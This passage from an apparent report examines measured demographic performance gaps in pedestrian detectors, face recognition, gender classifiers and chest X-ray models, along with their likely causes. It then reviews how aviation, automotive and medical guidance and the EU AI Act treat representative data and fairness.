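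Li and colleagues included only pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall, so a child had to be closer to the camera than an adult to be counted. At equal distances, the gap between children and adults is probably larger than the one they measured.

The remedy depends on the cause. In Chen and colleagues' breakdown of error, a shortage of pixels is noise, while a shortage of children in the training data adds variance. More images of children would reduce only the variance.

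Wilson and colleagues tested several explanations for the skin-tone gap in box placement. When they removed partly hidden people, the gap grew slightly, from 11.2 to 12.5 points. It also remained in daytime images, so neither occlusion nor darkness seemed to be the main cause. Lighter-skinned pedestrians outnumbered darker-skinned ones by about 3.5 to 1 in the training data. Giving darker-skinned pedestrians three times as much weight in training raised scores for both groups, from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned pedestrians and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned ones. The gap narrowed by only about one point, which is small compared with the variation between training runs.

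Khoshkdahan and colleagues provide a more direct test of training data, because they compared a small YOLOv12 model before and after extra training on pedestrian images from CityPersons. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, the results were mixed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Overall miss rate | 62.0% | 56.8% |
| Gap for leg position | 12.6 points | 6.8 points |
| Gap for elbow position | 7.7 points | 4.3 points |
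| Gap between side and back views | 7.7 points | 11.5 points |

The extra images widened one gap and narrowed two others. Being common in the data did not guarantee good detection. About 75% of the pedestrians in the evaluation data had straight arms, yet all eight detectors missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. The detectors learned from other datasets, but straight arms are probably common in those too. A bent elbow may make a person's outline easier to recognise.

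The existing studies therefore show that training data can change a detector's gaps, but they do not show that a shortage of children in the data causes the age gap. Size and occlusion are at least as plausible explanations, and all three could contribute.

### What complete cars add

A detector's miss rate per image cannot be converted into a probability of a crash. A benchmark scores a detector on single camera images, whereas a car receives many images each second and may combine them with radar, and its software then has to determine whether to brake. Misses in consecutive images are also not independent, because a child who is small, poorly lit or half hidden in one image will usually still be so in the next. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images, the chance of missing the same child in ten consecutive images would therefore be higher than the roughly 1 in 3,700 expected if misses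 were independent.

Other sensors could also change the gaps. Radar does not respond to skin tone, so it might compensate for a camera that does. It may help children less, since a smaller body can return a weaker signal. Measuring the combined effect requires testing complete cars.

The American Automobile Association (AAA) ran such tests for *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), driving four cars at dummies on a closed course. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40% of runs and a child dummy in 11%. The child darted out from between two parked cars and the adult did not, so these figures don't measure an age gap. A fair comparison would test both dummies in both situations.

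In 2019, AAA tested four car models at night, and none avoided an adult dummy. AAA later repeated the test at 25 mph with newer versions of the same models. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that these cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs, although results varied between models. This progress matters because about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night.

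The 2025 tests also found a gap that the image studies had not looked for. AAA dressed the dummy in the reflective, fluorescent clothing that road workers and emergency crews wear so that drivers can see them more easily. The clothing caused no problems by day, but at night its effect ranged from better avoidance in some cars to no detection at all in others. In October 2026, the German motoring club ADAC found similar problems in six current models, from makers including BYD and Tesla. According to ntv's *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* (2026), some reacted to pedestrians in reflective clothing too late or not at all.

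Track tests have limits too. Euro NCAP's *AEB Pedestrian*, which describes the European safety-rating programme's tests, lists scenarios such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car or walking in the same direction, some run both by day and at night. But a few dummies cannot represent the variety of bodies, clothes and skin tones on a real street. Tests also usually involve few runs. AAA's 2019 results refer to sets of five runs, and a car that avoided the dummy in all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

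Both kinds of test can leave out wheelchair users. *The Future of Pedestrian Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2019) warns that much of the research on how pedestrians and automated vehicles interact assumes able-bodied people, and that models based on this assumption could misjudge how someone in a wheelchair will cross a road. Li and colleagues did not label disability because it is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. Khoshkdahan and colleagues did not test wheelchair users separately, but the large gaps for hidden hips, knees and ankles give some reason for concern because a wheelchair changes the appearance of the lower body. A track test could cover wheelchair users without labelling any images, by repeating the standard crossings with a dummy seated in a wheelchair.

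## Measured gaps in medical and face-recognition systems

Researchers have measured large gaps between groups in both medical and face-recognition systems. They have had more trouble explaining these gaps, because companies rarely disclose their training data and hospital records contain errors. In medical screening, as in pedestrian detection, the more dangerous error is usually a missed case. But a false match in face recognition, unlike a pedestrian detector's false alarm, identifies a real person, whom the police may then question or arrest. Testers therefore have to compare groups on false matches as well as missed ones.

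### Programs that label faces by gender

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. In the two public benchmarks they examined first, 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin. They therefore built a new benchmark from the official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist made the final skin-type classifications. The table gives the error rates.

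| Program | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the photographs but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. A company that published only its overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%, would have hidden this disparity.

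Photographs from the African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have produced the gap in error rates. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis for South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. Error rates were 24% to 36% for darker-skinned women and zero for lighter-skinned women. The South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so their true error rate could be as high as 10%, still far below 24%.

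Image quality was therefore not the main cause. Outsiders cannot tell whether training data were, because none of the three companies documented the data it had used. Face++ made almost no errors on darker-skinned men, so a general shortage of dark-skinned faces is a poor explanation for its results. A shortage of dark-skinned women would fit better. A tendency to label hard-to-classify photographs "male" would also fit better, because the mistakes would then fall almost entirely on women. Outsiders could not test that explanation either, because the companies did not let users adjust the cut-off between the two labels.

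All three companies responded by releasing new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which were not named in the first audit. Amazon's program had an error rate of 31% for darker-skinned women and 9% overall, and Kairos's had rates of 23% and 7%.

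The comparison suggests that the publicity prompted the three companies to act, although Amazon and Kairos had no earlier results to compare with. It does not show how much of the improvement came from new training data, because an outside tester sees only the labels the systems return.

### False matches and missed matches

Face recognition proper comes in two forms. One-to-one matching checks whether two photographs show the same person, for example to unlock a phone. One-to-many search compares one photograph, called the probe, with a database and returns the most similar faces.

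In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on both one-to-one and one-to-many matching, using 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. Patrick Grother of NIST called a missed match on a phone "merely an inconvenience", because the owner can try again. But a false match in a one-to-many search puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

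*New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (Price, 2019) reports that false matches were more common for African American women in searches of an FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots. Some algorithms did not show this gap, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

Some indirect evidence suggests that training data matter here. Buolamwini and Gebru cite earlier research in which systems from Western countries and systems from Asian countries each tended to work better on their own populations. That would happen if developers trained mainly on local faces. But developers also choose designs and settings by testing on the faces they have, so the pattern can't be attributed to training data alone.

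NIST's *FRTE Demographics* provides a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how the error rates of one-to-one algorithms vary with age, sex and race. In slides with results up to 2026, Grother reports broad and lasting gains in accuracy and identifies the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

British police search custody photographs in the Police National Database with Cognitec software. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* dates the version they use to 2020. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested this version for its report *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The test used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 for each combination of two sexes and three ethnic groups.

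When the person in the probe was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But unless users set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software returns nothing, it also returns candidates when the person is absent, and all of those are wrong. The next table shows how the threshold affects two error rates. The false-match rate is the share of searches for absent people that return any candidate. The missed-match rate is the share of searches for people in the database that do not return the right photograph in the top two results.

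| Threshold | False matches, Black women | False matches, white women | Missed matches, Black men | Missed matches, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 0.80 | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 38.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.70 | 71.6% | 14.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software misses matches for Black and white men about equally often but produces far more false matches for Black women than for white women. At 0.90, false matches disappear for everyone, but a gap in missed matches appears. The worst-served group also changes, since Black men have the highest missed-match rate at 0.90 but a false-match rate of only 0.4% at 0.80.

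Measuring a gap as a ratio or as a difference can also change which threshold looks fairer. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the ratio between Black and white women's false-match rates from about 100 to about 5, but increases the difference from 10 percentage points to 57.

The hundredfold ratio, which newspapers quoted, is also imprecise. The 82 white women in the test account for roughly 800 searches, so a rate of 0.1% is about one false match. The rate for Black women is more reliable, but the National Physical Laboratory still reports a standard error of 2.6 points. The 60 Black women account for nearly 600 searches, which would give a standard error of about 1.2 points if the searches were independent. They are not, because a person who resembles somebody in the database tends to produce a false match in every photograph. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about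 5% to 15%, which is still far above the rate for white women.

### What the police test says about causes

The test database was balanced, so unequal numbers of custody photographs did not cause the gap. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test, on the same photographs, of the algorithm that the Home Office has chosen for its new facial-matching service. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 (Idemia uses a different scale), the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned nobody for those who were not. The faces and photographs therefore did not make the Cognitec gap unavoidable.

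Gaps appeared when the laboratory moved the threshold outside that range. At a setting strict enough to miss 5% of people overall, the algorithm missed 9.8% of Black women and 4.7% of Black men.

Neither test provides evidence about training data. Idemia's algorithm may have been trained on more faces or a more representative set, or it may have a better design. Although its perfect score included no false matches among 60 Black women, up to 5% of Black women could still be prone to one. The photographs were sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often start from a blurred frame of security video. On such images, the range of thresholds with no errors could shrink or disappear.

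### The threshold in use

The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold on the Cognitec system to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that the more accurate setting produced fewer potential suspects. Wilding and Boffey found in the council's documents that the share of searches returning a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

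That fall is much larger than the laboratory results would predict if most of the lost matches had been correct. In the test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only 8% of the correct matches. Either most of the results the police lost were false, or correct matches score much lower on real police images than on the test photographs. The Home Office and the council have refused to say which threshold is now in use, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

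Only observation of a working system could reveal that users had a reason to prefer the less fair setting. A fairness certificate would have covered the threshold the verifier assumed, and a laboratory experiment would have used one the researchers chose.

UK police guidance requires a trained user and an investigating officer to check every potential match. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises an inspection published in November 2026. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence and needs further enquiries, and that some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces. They also reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

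A false match in a search of this kind harms the person in the database, not the person in the probe, so error rates alone are not enough to work out who is harmed. The National Physical Laboratory therefore calculated whose photographs would come up as false top matches if the probes followed national arrest figures. At a threshold of 0.70, 9% of those photographs would be of Black women, who account for only about 1% of the arrests, and 29% would be of white men, who account for 69%.

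That calculation still assumes a balanced database, and the real one holds more than 19 million photographs. If their demographics match the same arrest figures, about 190,000 show Black women and 13 million show white men, compared with 30,000 of each in the test. A larger pool of similar faces creates more chances of a false match, so the rate for white men could be much higher in practice. The test shows that the algorithm treats groups differently under equal conditions, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap in the real database.

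Records from live use reflect real conditions, but the numbers are often too small. The UK Parliament's science office, POST, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live face-recognition cameras in 2024–25 were correct. Ten false alerts are too few to compare groups.

US regulators barred a retailer for five years from using face recognition in its shops. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that false matches were more common in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities. This is good evidence of harm but weak evidence about its cause, since those shops may also have had poorer cameras or longer watchlists.

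### Missed disease in chest X-rays

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three public collections of X-rays, and then on all three together (707,626 images from 129,819 patients). They studied the output "no finding", which means that the network detected no disease. The underdiagnosis rate for group g is the share of its ill patients who nevertheless receive this output:

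Pr(Ŷ = no finding | ill, G = g)

This is the miss rate for disease of any kind. A hospital that used such a network to decide the order in which doctors see patients would see these patients last.

In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. It was often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. In the NIH collection, the rate was highest for men and patients over 80, but the result for the over-80s depended on only 37 images.

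A shortage of training images explains little of this. Women supplied 48% of the Boston images. Patients under 20 supplied only 2%, so a shortage could plausibly explain their results. But combining the collections doubled the number of their images to about 17,000, and they remained the most underdiagnosed age group. The smallest combined groups did not consistently have the worst results either. These comparisons are between existing groups, but the experiments that changed the sex ratio of X-ray training sets give better evidence of how a group's share of the data affects results.

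Differing disease rates are a stronger explanation, at least for age. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with high underdiagnosis rates had low rates of the opposite error, reporting disease in a healthy person. They argue that this pattern shows selective underdiagnosis, because random noise would increase both errors. The pattern does rule out simple noise, but a network trained on representative data with perfect labels can also produce it.

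Suppose that 100 young and 100 old patients have X-rays that are equally hard to read, and that 30 of the young patients and 60 of the old ones are ill. A network that can distinguish young from old and picks the more likely answer will output "no finding" for all the young patients and "disease" for all the old ones. It will miss all 30 ill young patients and raise false alarms for the 40 healthy old ones. Collecting more X-rays of young people would not change this, because the network's estimate of their disease rate is already correct.

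A statistical explanation for the gap does not help the ill young patients whose disease is missed. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease rates differ. A limit on each group's miss rate would also protect these patients. A hospital could meet such a limit by using a different threshold for each group, but this would cause more false alarms. The hospital would also need to know every patient's group and set thresholds for combinations of groups with few members.

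The reference labels are also a weak point, because software extracted them from radiologists' written reports and nobody had checked whether it worked equally well for every group. Label errors could make the measured gap too small or too large. Undiagnosed cases can hide part of a gap, as in the earlier screening example. But if the software wrongly recorded disease in healthy women, the network's correct answers would count as misses, and the true gap would be smaller than the measured one.

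The data also cover only people who had an X-ray, so they could miss the most serious kind of underdiagnosis, in which a doctor never orders one. Some figures cover even fewer people. The Boston hospital recorded race and insurance only for patients admitted to intensive care, so about 100,000 images lack this information. The NIH hospital admits patients because they have an illness its researchers are studying.

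Newer models have not removed the gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) examines a large pretrained network that links X-rays with text. On the Boston images, the network's underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by around 20 percentage points. Both groups were too large (more than 25,000 each) for chance to explain the difference. The group with the higher underdiagnosis rate again had the lower overdiagnosis rate, so differing disease rates may explain part of this gap too.

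### A label that measured the wrong thing

The cause of bias is clearest in the US hospital algorithm mentioned in the first section, which used health costs to measure medical need. The algorithm predicted each patient's future costs, and hospitals offered extra care to patients whose predicted costs were high. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

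The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. The problem was that the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care.

More representative sampling would not have helped. Suppose patients with five chronic illnesses cost $10,000 a year if they are white and $8,000 if they are Black. A model trained on a few hundred Black patients will estimate their cost at roughly $8,000. A model trained on a million will estimate it at almost exactly $8,000 and rank them below equally sick white patients even more consistently.

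Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84%. They could identify the cause because they had the algorithm's scores, the patients' costs and separate records of their illnesses. Outside testers of commercial face-recognition software have not had comparable data.

### Fair at one hospital, unfair at the next

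A network can also pass a fairness test on data from the source it was trained on and fail on data from elsewhere. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

Yang and colleagues first looked for the source of the gaps in Boston. Networks trained only to detect disease also contained enough information to predict a patient's age, sex and race. The more information about age a network contained, the larger its age gap in underdiagnosis tended to be (correlation 0.82). This suggests that the networks used signs of age as a shortcut to the diagnosis, although the researchers note that a network can contain such information without using it.

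Several training methods then closed the gaps in Boston. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Methods that removed demographic information from the network, or focused on the worst-served group, could eliminate this difference with little loss of AUC. Drawing training images evenly from each group narrowed gaps only in some cases. For the "no finding" output, smaller gaps in error rates came with larger gaps in calibration, the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem predicts.

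The improvements often did not carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues compared gaps in Boston with gaps elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute. For age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.98. But the correlation was weak in three combinations and negative in five, where networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Overall accuracy transferred much more reliably, so a hospital that checks only accuracy could miss a new gap between groups.

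Yang and colleagues trained one network on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, where its underdiagnosis rates for women and men differed by 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

A shortage of women at Stanford is an unlikely explanation, since they supplied 41% of the images there and 48% in Boston. Other differences were much larger, such as the share of images labelled "no finding", which was 10% at Stanford and 40% in Boston. Training data can therefore have about the same proportion of women as the population a network is used on and still be unrepresentative of it in ways that affect one sex more than the other.

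Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a network when data from the new hospital are unavailable. Choosing the network that contained the least demographic information led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston, on average, across 42 combinations of hospital data, diagnosis and attribute. This rule does not suit every disease. For example, sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so a network that ignored it would lose useful information.

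Whatever rule is used to select a network, it must still be tested at the hospital that will use it, and such tests need many patients. A collapsed lung appears in 3.4% of the Boston images. By the earlier calculation, a tester needs 323 true cases to measure a true-positive rate of about 0.70 to within 5 points. Finding that many cases in a group that makes up 5% of patients would take about 190,000 X-rays, even if every image came from a different person. Hospitals could reach that number sooner by pooling their results, but a pooled figure would hide the differences between hospitals that Yang and colleagues found.

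## What safety guidance and law require

Safety guidance for aircraft, cars and medical devices covers representative data, and the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act legally requires such data for many systems. None of these documents limits the gap in performance between groups or sets a maximum miss rate for any group.

### The dataset as part of the specification

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) is a French white paper for engineers who certify aircraft, trains and cars. Certification depends on a specification, the complete set of requirements that the finished system must meet. The paper uses the word "pedestrian" to show why a specification is difficult to write for a learned component. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. An engineer can write "person" instead,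 but the dictionary defines that as a "human", and each definition relies on another word that needs defining. Every non-mathematical definition has this problem, but it causes more trouble here because the requirement refers to a human and the component receives only pixels.

In practice, the component learns what counts as a pedestrian from its training images. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the dataset as part of the specification. Like any other requirement, it has to be correct, complete and consistent, and it may also need to be fair and representative. If the dataset does not represent the real environment, the specification is incomplete.

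If a carmaker's written requirements cover wheelchair users but its training images contain none, the two parts of the specification contradict each other. A reviewer can count the wheelchair users in the images and find the contradiction before anyone trains a network. Label bias is harder to spot, because a sick patient recorded as healthy looks like a healthy patient in the data.

### Assessing representativeness in three steps

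Delseny and colleagues use "representative" in the proportional sense, and their population consists of every observation possible in the system's field of application. They consider a precise assessment impossible, partly because the word has so many meanings, and instead suggest checking how the developer produced the sample:

1. Set the objectives. The developer defines the population using the operational design domain. If nobody fully knows the conditions in that domain, the developer has to restrict the system's use.
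2. Prepare a sampling plan. A developer who wants statistical confidence draws observations at random, either from the whole population or separately from groups within it. Otherwise, an expert judges whether the sample is relevant.
3. Evaluate the plan. The developer looks for human, systematic and random errors that the plan could produce, for instance by repeating the sampling, and checks that they stay below an acceptable limit. This step can expose a bad plan but cannot prove that a plan is good.

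Stratified sampling draws separately from each group and keeps the groups' shares the same as in the population, so the sample can still have too few people from a small group to measure that group's miss rate.

Delseny and colleagues suggest using a rarefaction curve, a method from ecology, to decide how much data to collect. Ecologists sample a habitat until the curve flattens, which means new samples have stopped adding species. A carmaker could count the combinations of age, clothing and posture in its street images and stop when new images add none. A flat curve shows only that this way of collecting images has stopped finding new combinations. Camera cars that film only during school hours could produce a flat curve even if the images include hardly any children.

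The white paper's caveat that nobody can demonstrate representativeness for an unknown population is correct if demonstrating it means comparing the sample's distribution with the population's. Pollsters can justify a sample without knowing how opinions are distributed by drawing it at random from a register of voters, but no such register exists for the people who will cross a road in front of a car. A carmaker can still verify a more modest claim without knowing the population, such as that its test images contain at least 323 different children.

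Representativeness is also harder to check in images than in tables. A developer can compare the ages listed in a table with a census, but an image has no column for age, posture or background. Delseny and colleagues regard mammograms as one of the easier cases. The nearly 90,000 images in one set showed the same part of the body and came from a carefully calibrated process, so they varied mostly because of factors such as the patient's age, genetics and body size. For video of open environments, they consider the same approach futile unless the developer severely restricts the operational design domain. A developer can still detect some failures by checking whether new images differ from the training data.

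### Fairness as the removal of correlations

In their white paper, Delseny and colleagues discuss fairness as part of data representativeness. A machine-learning component learns correlations from its data. Some reflect properties that matter for the task and hold for new cases, so they make the component more accurate. Others appear in the dataset only by chance, as with a well-known classifier that used snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. Delseny and colleagues attribute unwanted correlations to unrepresentative data, unbalanced samples and errors in recording or labelling. Developers can remove these correlations from the data or add a constraint to the training, and Delseny and colleagues expect accuracy to improve as a result.

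That expectation fits the wolf and husky example, but fairness constraints often reduce accuracy, as they did in the CertiFair experiments. Some gaps also don't come from accidental correlations. Children really are smaller than adults, and Black patients in the US hospital data cost less than equally sick white patients.

Without a measure that compares groups, engineers cannot use this account of fairness as a pass-or-fail test. Once they have measured a gap between groups, the account suggests where to look for the cause.

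### The dispute over training data

Because representativeness is so hard to assess, some members of the white paper's working group proposed requiring it only of the test data, which provide the evidence that a system complies. Delseny and colleagues call this idea "very controversial" and object that developers might discover weaknesses in their training data late, when they are expensive to correct, and would lose one level of verification.

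The experiments described earlier support parts of both positions. In the worked example based on Rolf and colleagues' formula, requiring training data to match the population would have made the component worse. But leaving all women out of the census data made Ceccon and colleagues' random forest miss many more high-earning women. A good test set would have revealed this only after training.

The second objection is weaker when the training and test data come from the same source. If neither set includes people who rarely visit a hospital, comparing the two sets will not reveal that these people are missing. An extra level of verification helps only if the checker compares the data with independent information about the population.

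Much of the disagreement disappears if training data must include every relevant group but need not match each group's share of the population. This requirement would catch a missing group early and still let the developer include extra people from groups that are hard to learn. Validation data need attention too, because biased labels in them can put the decision threshold in the wrong place, as in the mammogram experiment.

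### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cites the white paper as a source of good practice in Issue 02 of its concept paper, published in March 2024. The concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works with them. It consists of numbered objectives, most with suggested ways to comply. EASA can apply it to individual certification projects, although it is not final regulation.

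The developer first describes the operational design domain as a list of parameters with ranges, such as brightness and contrast for a camera. The developer then sets requirements for the data, including completeness and representativeness, and divides the data into training, validation and test sets. EASA expects all three sets to be complete and representative, so it has not adopted the test-only proposal. For safety-related systems, the test set must share no data points with the other two.

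EASA's "completeness" means nearly the same as coverage. One suggested method divides each parameter's range into intervals, which turns the domain into a grid of boxes, and counts the data points in each box. For a speech recogniser that handles radio messages between pilots and controllers, ten accents, two sexes, three noise levels and three speaking speeds make 180 boxes. With 90,000 recordings, the average box contains 500, but the box for women with one accent speaking fast in a noisy cockpit could still be empty.

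The count can reveal gaps only in the listed parameters. EASA gives accents as an example of the diversity that representative data should account for where relevant. If the developer leaves accents off the list, every box can be full even though some accents are missing. The developer's choice of parameters, made long before testing, therefore determines how far the data check covers fairness.

Representativeness, in EASA's terms, means that the data were sampled independently and "according to the right distribution". For simple parameters, EASA suggests standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, which compares observed counts with expected ones. Suppose that 90% of radio messages come from speakers with accent A and 10% from speakers with accent B. A set of 900 and 100 recordings matches perfectly. A set of 500 and 500 gives

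χ² = (500 − 900)²/900 + (500 − 100)²/100 ≈ 1,778

which is far above the 5% cut-off of 3.84. The second set would measure the error rate for accent B much more precisely, yet it fails the test. A developer who wants equal groups would have to persuade EASA that an equal split is the "right" distribution for the purpose, or reweight the results.

Simple parameters cannot fully describe an image, since nobody can list every possible background. For such data, EASA describes a function that estimates the probability that a dataset belongs to the domain. This could hide a fairness problem, because if the developer's own examples of the domain contain no wheelchair users, the function would not reject another dataset for lacking them.

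EASA draws on MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning for aviation. MLEAP found that developers have to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and much expert judgement.

Developers must also estimate how much worse a component could perform in use than in development. One standard bound, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

gap < √((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

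where n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the model is. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.23, so a component with 2% errors in training could have up to 25% in use. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large neural networks and suggests using a large test set instead. With 10,000 independent test cases, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.4 percentage points.

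Even that margin applies only to the overall error rate. If a group supplies 5% of the cases, a 28-point increase in that group's error rate alone would raise the overall rate by 1.4 points. A developer who wants assurance about a group has to calculate a separate bound from that group's test cases.

Formal proof plays a small part in the guidance. EASA expects it to help show that a model is robust, but notes that current methods appear limited to local evaluations. The fairness verifiers described earlier have much the same limitation on large networks.

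### EASA's objective on unfair bias

Under Objective ET-04 of the concept paper, the developer should avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias in the data or the trained model, as far as the bias could harm performance and safety. The suggested way to comply is a policy, procedure or other control that makes the development team aware of the problem. This does not require comparing error rates between groups, so a company could train its staff, record the training and still deliver a speech recogniser that misunderstands one accent twice as often as another. Testing against the general performance requirements might reveal the fault, but only if the requirements apply to each accent separately.

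EASA bases its ethics assessment on the European Commission's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary questionnaire from 2020. It asks developers whether they considered several definitions of fairness and how they measure the one they chose, but leaves the choice to them. EASA recognises that the fairness questions will not apply to every aviation system. A network that detects corrosion on an aircraft does not compare people, so its developer can record that fairness is not affected.

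EASA began turning this guidance into formal rules on 10 November 2025 with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Waller's *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* gives a version of the bias objective intended for the new rules. This version covers unfair bias "during the operations" and is broader because it drops the condition that the bias must affect performance or safety. It still does not specify a measure.

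NPA 2025-07 provides a general framework. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) does not mention a second proposal in the list of its recent work on AI. The list does include a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, released in June and open for comment until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning, and to operations with no human user present. In those operations, nobody would be there to notice that a system was failing a particular group, so tests by group would matter more.

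### Road vehicles and medical devices

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published *ISO/PAS 8800*, which adds guidance on AI in cars to two existing standards. One covers hardware and software faults, and the other covers hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, such as poor camera visibility in the dark. Manufacturers derive requirements for their datasets from the vehicle's safety requirements, then check the data against them throughout the system's life. They can treat a pedestrian detector's tendency to miss children as a hazard in this process. But *ISO/PAS 8800* sets no maximum miss rate for children or any other group, so the manufacturer has to identify the hazard and set the limit.

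The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to specifying a group measure. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that manufacturers explain how well their data represent the intended patients and report performance both overall and for subgroups defined by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. For a diagnostic device, performance usually includes sensitivity (the true-positive rate), so these reports would show each group's miss rate.

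The FDA sets no general limit on how much a device's performance may differ between subgroups. Its reviewers weigh any differences against the device's benefits, which can be difficult when samples are small. If a study includes only 15 patients with the disease from one group and the device detects it in about 90% of them, the reviewer cannot rule out that the device misses a quarter of cases in the wider group.

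### Article 10 of the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. Organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, are called deployers.

Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used and, where its purpose requires it, reflect the place and setting of use. The European Commission's 2021 proposal lacked the qualifiers "sufficiently" and "as far as possible", and few real datasets could have met its standard.

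"Sufficiently" allows for judgement, but Article 10 does not specify whether "representative" refers to population shares or coverage. A provider could call the 1,000 people in the screening example representative because of their proportions. An assessor could reject the same sample because it has too few true cases from group B to measure that group's miss rate precisely. The reference to groups supports the assessor's reading but does not settle the matter.

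Article 10 requires training, validation and test datasets to be representative, but allows a provider to meet the requirements through a combination of datasets. This could permit a training set with extra people from a small group, alongside a test set that matches the population. Read loosely, it could also permit a provider to include many children in the training data and none in the test data, so nobody could measure the miss rate for children.

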